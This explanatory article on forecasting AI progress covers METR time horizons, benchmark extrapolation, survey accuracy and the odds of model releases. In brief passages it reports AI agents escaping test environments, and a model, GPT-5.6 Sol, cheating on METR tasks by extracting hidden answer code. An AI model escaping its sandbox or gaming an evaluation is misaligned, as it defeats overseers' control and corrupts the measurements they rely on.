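Safety measures now use some computing power too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference (running models) that it covers. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a 20% overhead on all of it would cancel out about three months of growth. The real loss is smaller because OpenAI does not monitor everything this way, but a forecaster who looks only at the number of chips would miss it.

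The assumption of steady growth matters much less to a twelve-month forecast than to a longer one. The AI 2027 authors expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow. At the pace of progress they measured for 2025, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for the slowdown moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

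### The gap between internal and public models

Outsiders base their forecasts on the models they can use, so they are also guessing, often without saying so, how far ahead the companies' unreleased models are. *AI 2027* has the leading company use a model called Agent-1 internally to speed up its own research. One reader, commenting on the authors' review, had taken this to mean at least four months of unreleased progress. The reader guessed that by early 2026 the lag was only about a month, partly because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A short interval between releases limits how long the newer model can have been waiting only if the company finished the newer model after releasing the older one.

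The July break-in gave outsiders a rare look at an unreleased OpenAI model. One of the models involved was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI described it as a research prototype that it had never meant to release. Such a model has no release lag to measure, because the public never gets it. One of the three Claude models in Anthropic's incidents was also an internal research model.

Some models are available only to selected customers. Anthropic, for example, gives certain partners access to Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking that it puts on models for ordinary customers, such as Fable 5. Anyone forecasting what "the public" can do with AI therefore needs to specify which customers that includes.

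Safety decisions can widen or narrow the gap between a company's internal and public models. Holding back a finished model widens it, while stopping training gives the public models time to catch up. The assumption of a constant lag is therefore weakest just after an incident, when outsiders most want to know what models the companies have.

### Which company leads, and by how much

*AI 2027* places the competitors of OpenBrain, its fictional company, three to nine months behind. The authors stated this assumption and explained that they invented the company to avoid singling out a real one. A clear leader keeps the plot manageable because most of the important decisions happen at one company. If three companies were level, the authors would have had to work out at every step how each would react to the other two.

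By early 2026 the authors judged that the top US company's lead was more like zero to two months. In November, Amodei similarly said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The reader who commented on internal models went further and argued that no company was in the lead any more, since each had focused on different things and was ahead in different areas. If so, a scenario's writers have to specify what its leader is best at for the size of the lead to be meaningful.

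### Changing one assumption

Writers can fairly reply that they have to fix something. If a story allowed for every possible leader, policy and rate of growth, nobody could use it to check a plan. But readers can change one assumption at a time and see which conclusions survive. Take this invented scenario for 2027:

> In January, Ash has the best AI model and is six months ahead of its closest competitor, Birch. In March, Ash's agents get out of a test environment, and the company stops training its next model for six weeks. Birch does not pause. Ash's new model comes out six weeks late but is still far better than anything else on sale, so few customers leave. Other companies see that Ash lost little by pausing and promise to do the same.

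In this variation, Ash starts the year only one month ahead, and everything else stays the same. For simplicity, both companies progress at the same speed and release each model as soon as they finish training it.

| Conclusion | Six-month lead | One-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ash's new model is six weeks late | Yes | Yes |
| Ash is first to release a model this good | Yes, by about four and a half months | No, Birch is first by about 12 days |
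| Extra time customers wait for a model this good | Six weeks | One month |
| Few customers leave Ash | Likely | Doubtful |
| Other companies promise to pause too | Plausible | Less plausible |

Ash stays in front as long as its lead is longer than the six-week pause. *AI 2027* assumed a lead of three to nine months, which is always long enough. Its authors later reported a range of zero to two months, and only a lead near the top of that range would outlast the pause. A scenario writer could therefore ignore uncertainty about whether the lead was four months or eight, but Ash would fall behind if the lead were only one month.

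Customers can buy whichever model comes out first, so a pause by Ash delays them by the length of the pause or the length of Ash's lead, whichever is shorter. When the race is close, a pause by one company delays the best available model less and is more likely to change which company makes it. It is then safer to forecast what AI will be able to do in December than which company will be ahead.

The last two conclusions depend on judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Yet it announced its six-week delay when, by Amodei's account, the race was close, so a narrow lead doesn't rule out a pause. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, but a single day's share price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting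 to something else.

The scenario also assumes that Birch keeps going while Ash pauses. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training within weeks of each other. If Birch stops for the same six weeks as Ash, Ash stays ahead even if its lead is only one month, and customers wait the full six weeks however long the lead is.

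## How well can benchmark scores and revenue be predicted a year ahead?

At the end of 2024, several hundred people who follow AI predicted where it would be a year later. Their median forecasts were close for most benchmark scores, but their median forecast for AI companies' revenue was only about half the actual figure. Benchmark scores are easier to predict because they have often risen at a fairly steady rate, which a forecaster can extend into the next year. This works until the pace changes, models become too capable for the test to measure, or someone alters the test, all of which happened in 2026.

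### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation needs a starting value and a rate. METR's task time horizon suits it well, because it has grown roughly exponentially:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the starting time horizon, *t* is the number of months ahead and *d* is the doubling time in months. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the forecast for February 2027 is 12 × 2^(12/7), or about 39 hours. If it doubles every four months, the forecast is 12 × 2³ = 96 hours.

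Forecasters estimate *d* from past models, and the result depends on how far back they look. METR's original estimate was seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a later analysis, gets about 3.5 months from models released since the start of 2024, which means a tenfold increase each year. In Lee's article, the time horizon rises from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a 45-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling every 5.3 months. Lee's figures give a doubling time of only three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

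The starting value can matter even more. The formula carries forward the uncertainty in METR's estimate, which ran from 5 to 66 hours:

| Time horizon in February 2026 | February 2027, doubling every 7 months | February 2027, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| 12 hours | 39 hours | 96 hours |
| 66 hours | 217 hours | 528 hours |

Using the faster doubling time instead of the slower one multiplies the forecast by 2.4, but using the top of the interval instead of the bottom multiplies it by 13. A trend line fitted to many models is usually a better starting point than the latest record because it depends less on any one noisy measurement.

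The interval is so wide because of how METR makes the measurement. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by paying professionals to attempt them. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. A simple version of that curve is:

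P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^k)

*T* is the time a person needs for the task, *H* is the time horizon, or the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. To estimate *H*, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks but acknowledged that the newest models already failed relatively few of them. In May, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

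In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

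Four months after February, the formula gives a time horizon of 18 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 24 hours with a four-month doubling time. Both fall inside the first two of METR's intervals, so the test could not show which doubling time was right. Under the standard scoring, the test could not even rule out that the time horizon had stayed at 12 hours.

Extrapolation is safer over shorter periods. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended the trend by only six months to set an upper limit on what OpenAI's models might soon be able to do. Over six months, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the time horizon by 1.8 and a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 2.8, so choosing the wrong one causes a smaller error than it would over a year.

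### Why percentage scores level off

The time horizon has no upper limit, but most benchmarks report the percentage of problems a model solves, and a straight line through those scores eventually passes 100%. Forecasters can avoid this by extrapolating the trend in the odds of success, which are the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing.

Suppose the odds quadruple every year. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1. Its successors have odds of 4 to 1 (80%) after one year, 16 to 1 (94%) after two and 64 to 1 (98.5%) after three. The odds grow at the same rate each year, but the score rises by 30 points in the first year, 14 in the second and about 4 in the third.

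On SWE-bench Verified, the older coding benchmark, the best score rose from 55% in late 2024 to 80.9% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by about 3.5. The same growth in the odds during 2026 would have taken the score to 94% by December, whereas a straight line would have reached an impossible 107%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, about eight months earlier than the odds method predicted.

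Faulty problems can lower the ceiling further. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites estimates that 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified's problems contain errors. Once the best models score in the low nineties, another point or two may come from luck or from answers that appeared in their training data.

Another way around the ceiling is to combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts 37 benchmarks on one scale with no fixed maximum. In January 2026 the top score was 154 and had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra extended this trend to forecast 169 for December. She calculated that 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but expected a score nearer 80% because progress slows near the top.

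### What forecasters expected of 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran its first forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It recruited people mainly through posts on X and its monthly newsletter, and kept 421 respondents after filtering. They were not representative of the public or of AI researchers. Of the 73% who reported professional or academic experience in AI, most had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

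The table gives every median forecast and its outcome, as Epoch AI reports them. On the RE-Bench scale, 0 is the performance of the code that models start with, and 1 is that of an expert's solution. For the risk levels, the forecast is the probability that OpenAI would report an increase.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
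| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI risk level: cybersecurity | Low | 60% chance of medium | Yes |
| OpenAI risk level: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium | 30% chance of high | Yes |
| OpenAI risk level: persuasion | Medium | 40% chance of high | Category removed |
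| OpenAI risk level: model autonomy | Low | 65% chance of medium | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly by luck. On 20 December, with the survey still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement. Those earlier forecasts were much too low and later ones were a little too high, so the overall median came out at 40%.

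Forecasters made their largest error on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might attract scrutiny. Forecasters also relied on an outdated figure from AI Digest, which had given 35% as the best score so far. AI Digest was unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

OpenAI's risk levels come from its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The survey's medians were on the correct side of 50% for cybersecurity and autonomy but on the wrong side for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that models would invent new threats, but OpenAI's definition also covered giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. Across the three questions with known answers, the medians have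 a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three related questions about one company are too few to show much about forecasting skill.

The largest error in the survey was in the revenue forecast. Part of it came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the three companies' combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, closing two-fifths of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest was a real forecasting error, because revenue grew 4.8 times in the year.

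Cotra also overestimated progress on most of the benchmarks and underestimated revenue, predicting only about $17 billion. AI enthusiasts are usually accused of the opposite, expecting businesses to find AI useful much sooner than businesses do. The survey's respondents did fit that stereotype on public concern, which they expected to rise about fivefold but which rose by about half.

Some respondents also gave 80% ranges. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of those ranges should contain the outcome:

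| Question | Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

Forecasters' ranges were slightly wider than necessary on three of the five benchmarks, but much too narrow on revenue. Between 111 and 149 people gave usable ranges for each question, but this tests only seven outcomes, because a surprising result throws off everyone's forecast at once. Anyone budgeting from such forecasts would be wise to use a much wider revenue range than forecasters suggest.

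### How the forecasts for 2026 are doing

AI Digest's second survey closed on 25 January 2026. It again covered benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and added questions on how much AI speeds up people's work. One of its questions is the basis of Manifold's market on METR's doubling time. Prices there at one point implied a 53% chance of a doubling time under four months and a 5% chance of one over seven, so traders had largely stopped expecting METR's original trend to continue.

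Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for December 2026 with ranges:

| Measure | Value in January 2026 | Median for December | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60–300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1–7% |
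| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | +4 points | −10 to +8 points |

She soon thought her time-horizon forecast was too low, but METR's later results make it hard to score. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is below her 20th percentile if cheating counts as failure, and above her 80th percentile under either of the other two methods.

Revenue figures have a similar problem because they depend on how companies count sales through partners. In December, Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, so Anthropic and xAI needed only $10 billion between them to reach the bottom of Cotra's range. A widely reported figure from September was $70 billion, but according to Axios, it counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. That $20 billion accounting difference is larger than the 2025 survey's entire median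 forecast. Anyone writing a revenue question now has to specify how to count partner sales.

Cotra also listed ten tasks, in pairs. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance for each of the harder five. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her assessment as of 13 August:

| Area | Easier task | Harder task |
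|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film of festival quality: not done |
| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably possible | Make an excellent original game: not done |
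| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people told Cotra they doubted the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper alone. She judged that AI was progressing through the tasks 30–50% faster than she had predicted. This estimate is rough because she relied heavily on two AI models to help score her own forecasts. She also points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

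### What the expert panel expected

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did, and they disagreed widely. About half the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

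One of the panel's forecasts for 2026 proved too low almost at once. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. OpenAI had released the model on 11 December, while the survey was still open.

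A reader's comment on the institute's post makes the failure look less dramatic. The section had only 15 problems at the time, so each was worth almost 7 points. The four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, or 20%. The median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and on such a small test a single good model could exceed it by a wide margin. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast was still too low, but a miss of about three problems doesn't show that they misjudged progress by four years.

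In April 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success for the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, so the median expert forecast matched METR's original trend, whether or not the experts reasoned from it.

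Mythos was not a complete surprise either. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, written in mid-April, already discussed what METR would find when it tested the model. In both this survey and the one on LiveCodeBench Pro, the starting figure was out of date because a stronger model existed but nobody had published its score. Checking for such models is an easy way to improve a forecast.

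The panel's longer forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an 80% time horizon of 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. If the time horizon doubles every seven months from its May 2026 level of 3.1 hours, it will reach 8 hours in early 2027. If it doubles every four months, it will get there in the autumn of 2026. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 would mean doubling only about once every two and a half years. There may be good reasons to expect a slowdown, but forecasters who expect one should say what will cause it.

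Mathematics produced the panel's biggest surprise. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025 how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. The median answer was 60%, with a quarter of answers above 81% and a quarter below 30%. In November 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed, an AI-assisted proof settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

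The 60% forecast for 2040 scores reasonably well, with a Brier score of 0.16 against 0.49 or worse for the most sceptical quarter of experts. Its timing is harder to defend. Spread evenly over the period, a 60% chance by 2040 is about 6% a year, and most experts probably thought the proof more likely to come in the 2030s than in 2026. A one-year forecast based on their answers would therefore have given the proof a very low probability. The Brier score for the 2040 forecast doesn't reflect this, because it would be the same whether the proof came in 2026 or 2039.

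### When the pace changes

Forecasters have to decide whether a run of fast progress is noise or the start of a steeper trend before they have much data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves, including a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, by fitting each to part of the historical data and checking how well it predicted the rest. Three of four measures of AI ability showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

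That was in April. METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled relative to March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Researchers who followed the subject closely had expected less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models made it much harder to argue that there had been one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Someone looking only at public models could still have argued that.

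The cause of the acceleration matters for 2027. METR credited mainly AI's help with research, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. If spending is the main cause, the pace depends on whether investors keep increasing it. If AI's help with research is the main cause, better models could shorten the doubling time again.

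Even a brief change of pace can spoil a one-year forecast. If the doubling time in the earlier example fell from seven months to three and a half in August 2026, the time horizon in February 2027 would be just over 70 hours instead of 39.

OpenAI's figures for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, show an even sharper break. The company measures how well a model predicts material that it did not see in training:

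Loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(*pᵢ*)

The text has *N* tokens (words or parts of words), and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the latest models. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A forecaster extending that curve in December 2025 would have predicted almost no change in 2026.

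METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing and data, would have suggested a slowdown. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its set of unseen text is small.

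Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict its abilities. AI abilities improved enormously between 2023 and 2025 while the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed, because the gains came from later stages of training. When the loss did fall, nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. The company expects more new abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

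Narrower measures can jump too. One group of researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast the length of tasks that models could do without writing out their reasoning. They expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. Within months, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put OpenAI's new model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The model failed very few of the available tasks, so this estimate is also imprecise, but even the low end of the paper's wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

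### When the measure changes

Forecasters can also judge AI progress correctly and still miss the score when the benchmark changes. OSWorld's makers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages. After Epoch AI published its review of the 2025 survey, it raised the final OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%. This increased the median forecaster's error from about 6 points to almost 13. The RE-Bench result came from five of the seven original tasks, and the Cybench result from 39 of 40.

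Companies' own measures are even less stable. OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months after the survey closed, and dropped persuasion as a category. In May, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would also have no clear answer, since the new framework tracked them differently. The final results still count it as a yes because GPT-5.2 appeared to meet the old definition. That seems reasonable, but a stricter judge could have voided the question, which would have removed the survey's most obvious forecasting error on risk.

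SWE-bench Verified lost its value even though its problems stayed the same. In February 2026, OpenAI said that models had been trained on some of the problems and that many of the tests it had checked rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). A forecast of 94% for the end of 2026 could therefore be accurate but of little use to a software company. Question writers can reduce this problem by naming a successor benchmark in advance or asking about several benchmarks, but they can't do much if everyone stops running a test.

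Critics of METR's time horizon argue that it measures the wrong thing. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR agrees that the tasks are unrealistic, because they can be scored automatically, they involve no other people, and few penalize mistakes. These problems don't make the trend harder to predict, but they do limit how useful a correct prediction is for judging what AI will do in an office.

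The first detailed figures from inside AI companies suggest a large difference between benchmark results and everyday work. Naam reports that in everyday work, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons estimated from benchmark results are 41 and 33 times as long. This is partly because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. Company staff also give AI vague or impossible requests, for which Naam had to estimate a correction. But he finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would imply, so a constant conversion factor would not make benchmarks a reliable guide to everyday work. A company deciding how much work to hand over to AI next year would do better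 to record its own success rates for a few months and extrapolate from them.

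## Can a product release be given a probability?

Forecasters can estimate the chance of a product release from how often the company has released products before, or from prices on a prediction market. Both methods work fairly well for predicting whether OpenAI will release some new model in the next three months, but much less well for predicting the model's name or the week of its release, because a few people choose those and can change their minds late.

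### The usual gap between releases

Suppose a company releases a model every *m* months on average, and a release is equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one was. The chance of at least one release within *t* months is then:

P(release) = 1 − exp(−t/m)

To see why, divide the *t* months into *n* short, equal slices. The chance of a release in each slice is about t/(mn), so the chance of no release in any slice is (1 − t/(mn))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−t/m) as the slices get shorter. If releases come every four months on average, the chance of at least one in the next three months is 1 − exp(−0.75), or 53%.

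OpenAI's releases from February 2025 to September 2026 are a test case. This table leaves out the separate o-series models and GPT-5.3-Codex, a version for programming. For the last two models, it gives the date when ordinary customers got access.

| Model | Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 115 |
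| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 September 2026 | 57 |

The average gap between releases is 69 days. A forecaster at the end of 2025 would have known only the first four gaps, which average 72 days. That rate implies 3.8 releases in the first nine months of 2026, and OpenAI made four. It also implies a 72% chance of a release in any given quarter, and each of those three quarters had at least one.

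The formula gets the spacing wrong, though. With an average gap of 69 days, about a third of the gaps should be shorter than four weeks, which would be two or three of these eight, but the shortest was 29 days. A company needs time to test and launch each model, and it has little reason to make a month-old model look outdated. The formula therefore gives too high a probability soon after a release and probably too low a probability after a long wait.

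The choice of base rate matters more than whether to include GPT-5.3-Codex, which only shortens the average gap to 62 days. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, so a forecaster in January 2026 who counted only whole-number versions would have given GPT-6 a 34% chance of arriving by December.

### Why release dates are not random

Companies often launch models close together. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. If each of the four companies released something at random, once every ten weeks on average, the other three would all release something in the same week as an OpenAI launch only about once in 1,200 times. The companies may have been responding to one another, or all may have preferred early September to August. Either way,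 a forecaster who hears that one company is about to launch a model should raise the probability that its competitors will too.

A few people can also change a release date. At the US government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 only as a preview for a small group of partners. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna in Limited Preview* (2026), the Trump administration was then setting up a process for assessing new models before launch. OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access process the long-term default. In August, after the summer's escapes from test environments, the company slowed Astra's release to add safety tests.

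These decisions would have been very hard to predict from past dates, but the resulting gaps of 77 and 57 days were ordinary. A delay of a few weeks can easily change the answer to a question that closes on 30 June, but it has much less effect on the number of models a company releases in a year.

Outsiders often learn a model's name late as well. On 1 August, about five weeks before the release, OpenAI revealed a model called Astra, which it described as its next major model. The prediction market Polymarket opened a contract the same day, *OpenAI's Astra released by…?* (2026), with rules that allowed for names such as Astra 1, Astra 6, Astra X and GPT-6 Astra. Anyone asking about "GPT-6" in January therefore had to guess both when the next major model would come out and what OpenAI would call it.

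### How to read a market price

A winning Polymarket contract pays $1, so a price of 42 cents implies a probability of about 42%. A market report from April 2026 had GPT-6 at 42% by the end of June, 71% by the end of September and 83% by the end of December. Each figure includes the ones before it, so readers have to subtract to get the chance for each period:

| Period | Calculation | Probability |
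|---|---|---|
| By the end of June | 42 | 42% |
| July to September | 71 − 42 | 29% |
| October to December | 83 − 71 | 12% |
| Later or never | 100 − 83 | 17% |

If June ends without a release, the same prices imply a 50% chance of one from July to September, up from 29%, because those months hold 29 of the remaining 58 percentage points. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra for selected organisations on 3 September. Paying customers began to get it a day later, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*.

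The September price in that report was not a stable estimate. Orrery, a website that tracks Polymarket, recorded a price of 57% on 25 April, after a fall of 14.5 points in 24 hours (*Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?*, 2026). Traders had exchanged only $141 during that time. By 12 June, the contract had attracted 202 traders and about $10,000, according to Struct, another market tracker. With so little money involved, one person changing their mind can move the price enough to be mistaken for a response to news.

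Prices in a new market may not be consistent with each other. On 23 June, Polymarket's *GPT-5.6 released on...?* (2026) offered a contract for each possible release date. Only one date could be right, so the prices should have added up to about 100%, but the prices for dates up to 15 July alone totalled 238%. Many of these contracts had only $41 of trading. Dividing each price by the total roughly corrects for this and lowers the price for 9 July, the actual release date, from 21% to 9%.

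Traders were doing better a week later. On 1 July, Orrery's *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 9, 2026?* showed a price of 13% for 9 July, about four times what each day would get if the probability were spread evenly over the month. OpenAI confirmed the date only a day or two before the release, according to 9to5Mac.

### Markets against the formula

The table below compares six Polymarket prices with the formula's probabilities for the same days, which are calculated using only the gaps known at the time. The May prices come from *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model by...?*, which covered any new flagship model from the company. The August prices are for Astra. The outcomes follow the contracts' rules, which require the model to be available to the general public.

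| Date of price | Deadline | Market | Formula | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May | 31 May | 17% | 18% | No |
| 17 May | 30 June | 83% | 47% | No |
| 17 May | 30 September | 94% | 86% | Yes |
| 14 August | 31 August | 13% | 21% | No |
| 14 August | 15 September | 40% | 36% | Yes |
| 14 August | 30 September | 78% | 48% | Yes |

The market's Brier score is 0.19 and the formula's is 0.17, so the formula did slightly better overall, entirely because of the question with the June deadline. Traders were right that OpenAI would have a new model ready by then, but the government's request delayed its public release until July. Without that question, the market's score is 0.09 and the formula's is 0.16.

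Traders have an advantage over the formula once a company has announced something. In August, they knew that Astra existed and that OpenAI was doing extra safety tests on it, while the formula used only past release dates. The market also did far better at forecasting the release of a model named GPT-6. In late April, the 29-month gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 implied a 16% chance of GPT-6 by the end of September, while the market price was 57%.

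Still, six answers about two releases are too few to show which method is better. A systematic study would need prices taken at fixed intervals before many launches by several companies. It would also need to separate launches whose dates the companies had already announced, since those are easy to forecast.

Dune, a data platform, compared prices for stock market listings on Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi. For a company that listed on 12 June 2026, the two prices stayed within a point or two as they rose above 90%. Traders had put more than $2 million into each market. But in early June, Kalshi put the chance that OpenAI would list by the end of September at 59%, while Polymarket put it at 39%. Agreement between platforms doesn't prove that either is accurate, but a gap this wide, which someone relying on a single platform would miss, means that at least one price is well off, unless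 the two contracts have different rules.

### What inside information does to the price

In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new model by 13 December. Four of them made more than $13,000 in total, according to The Information, and the trades added to suspicions that some bettors had access to private company information.

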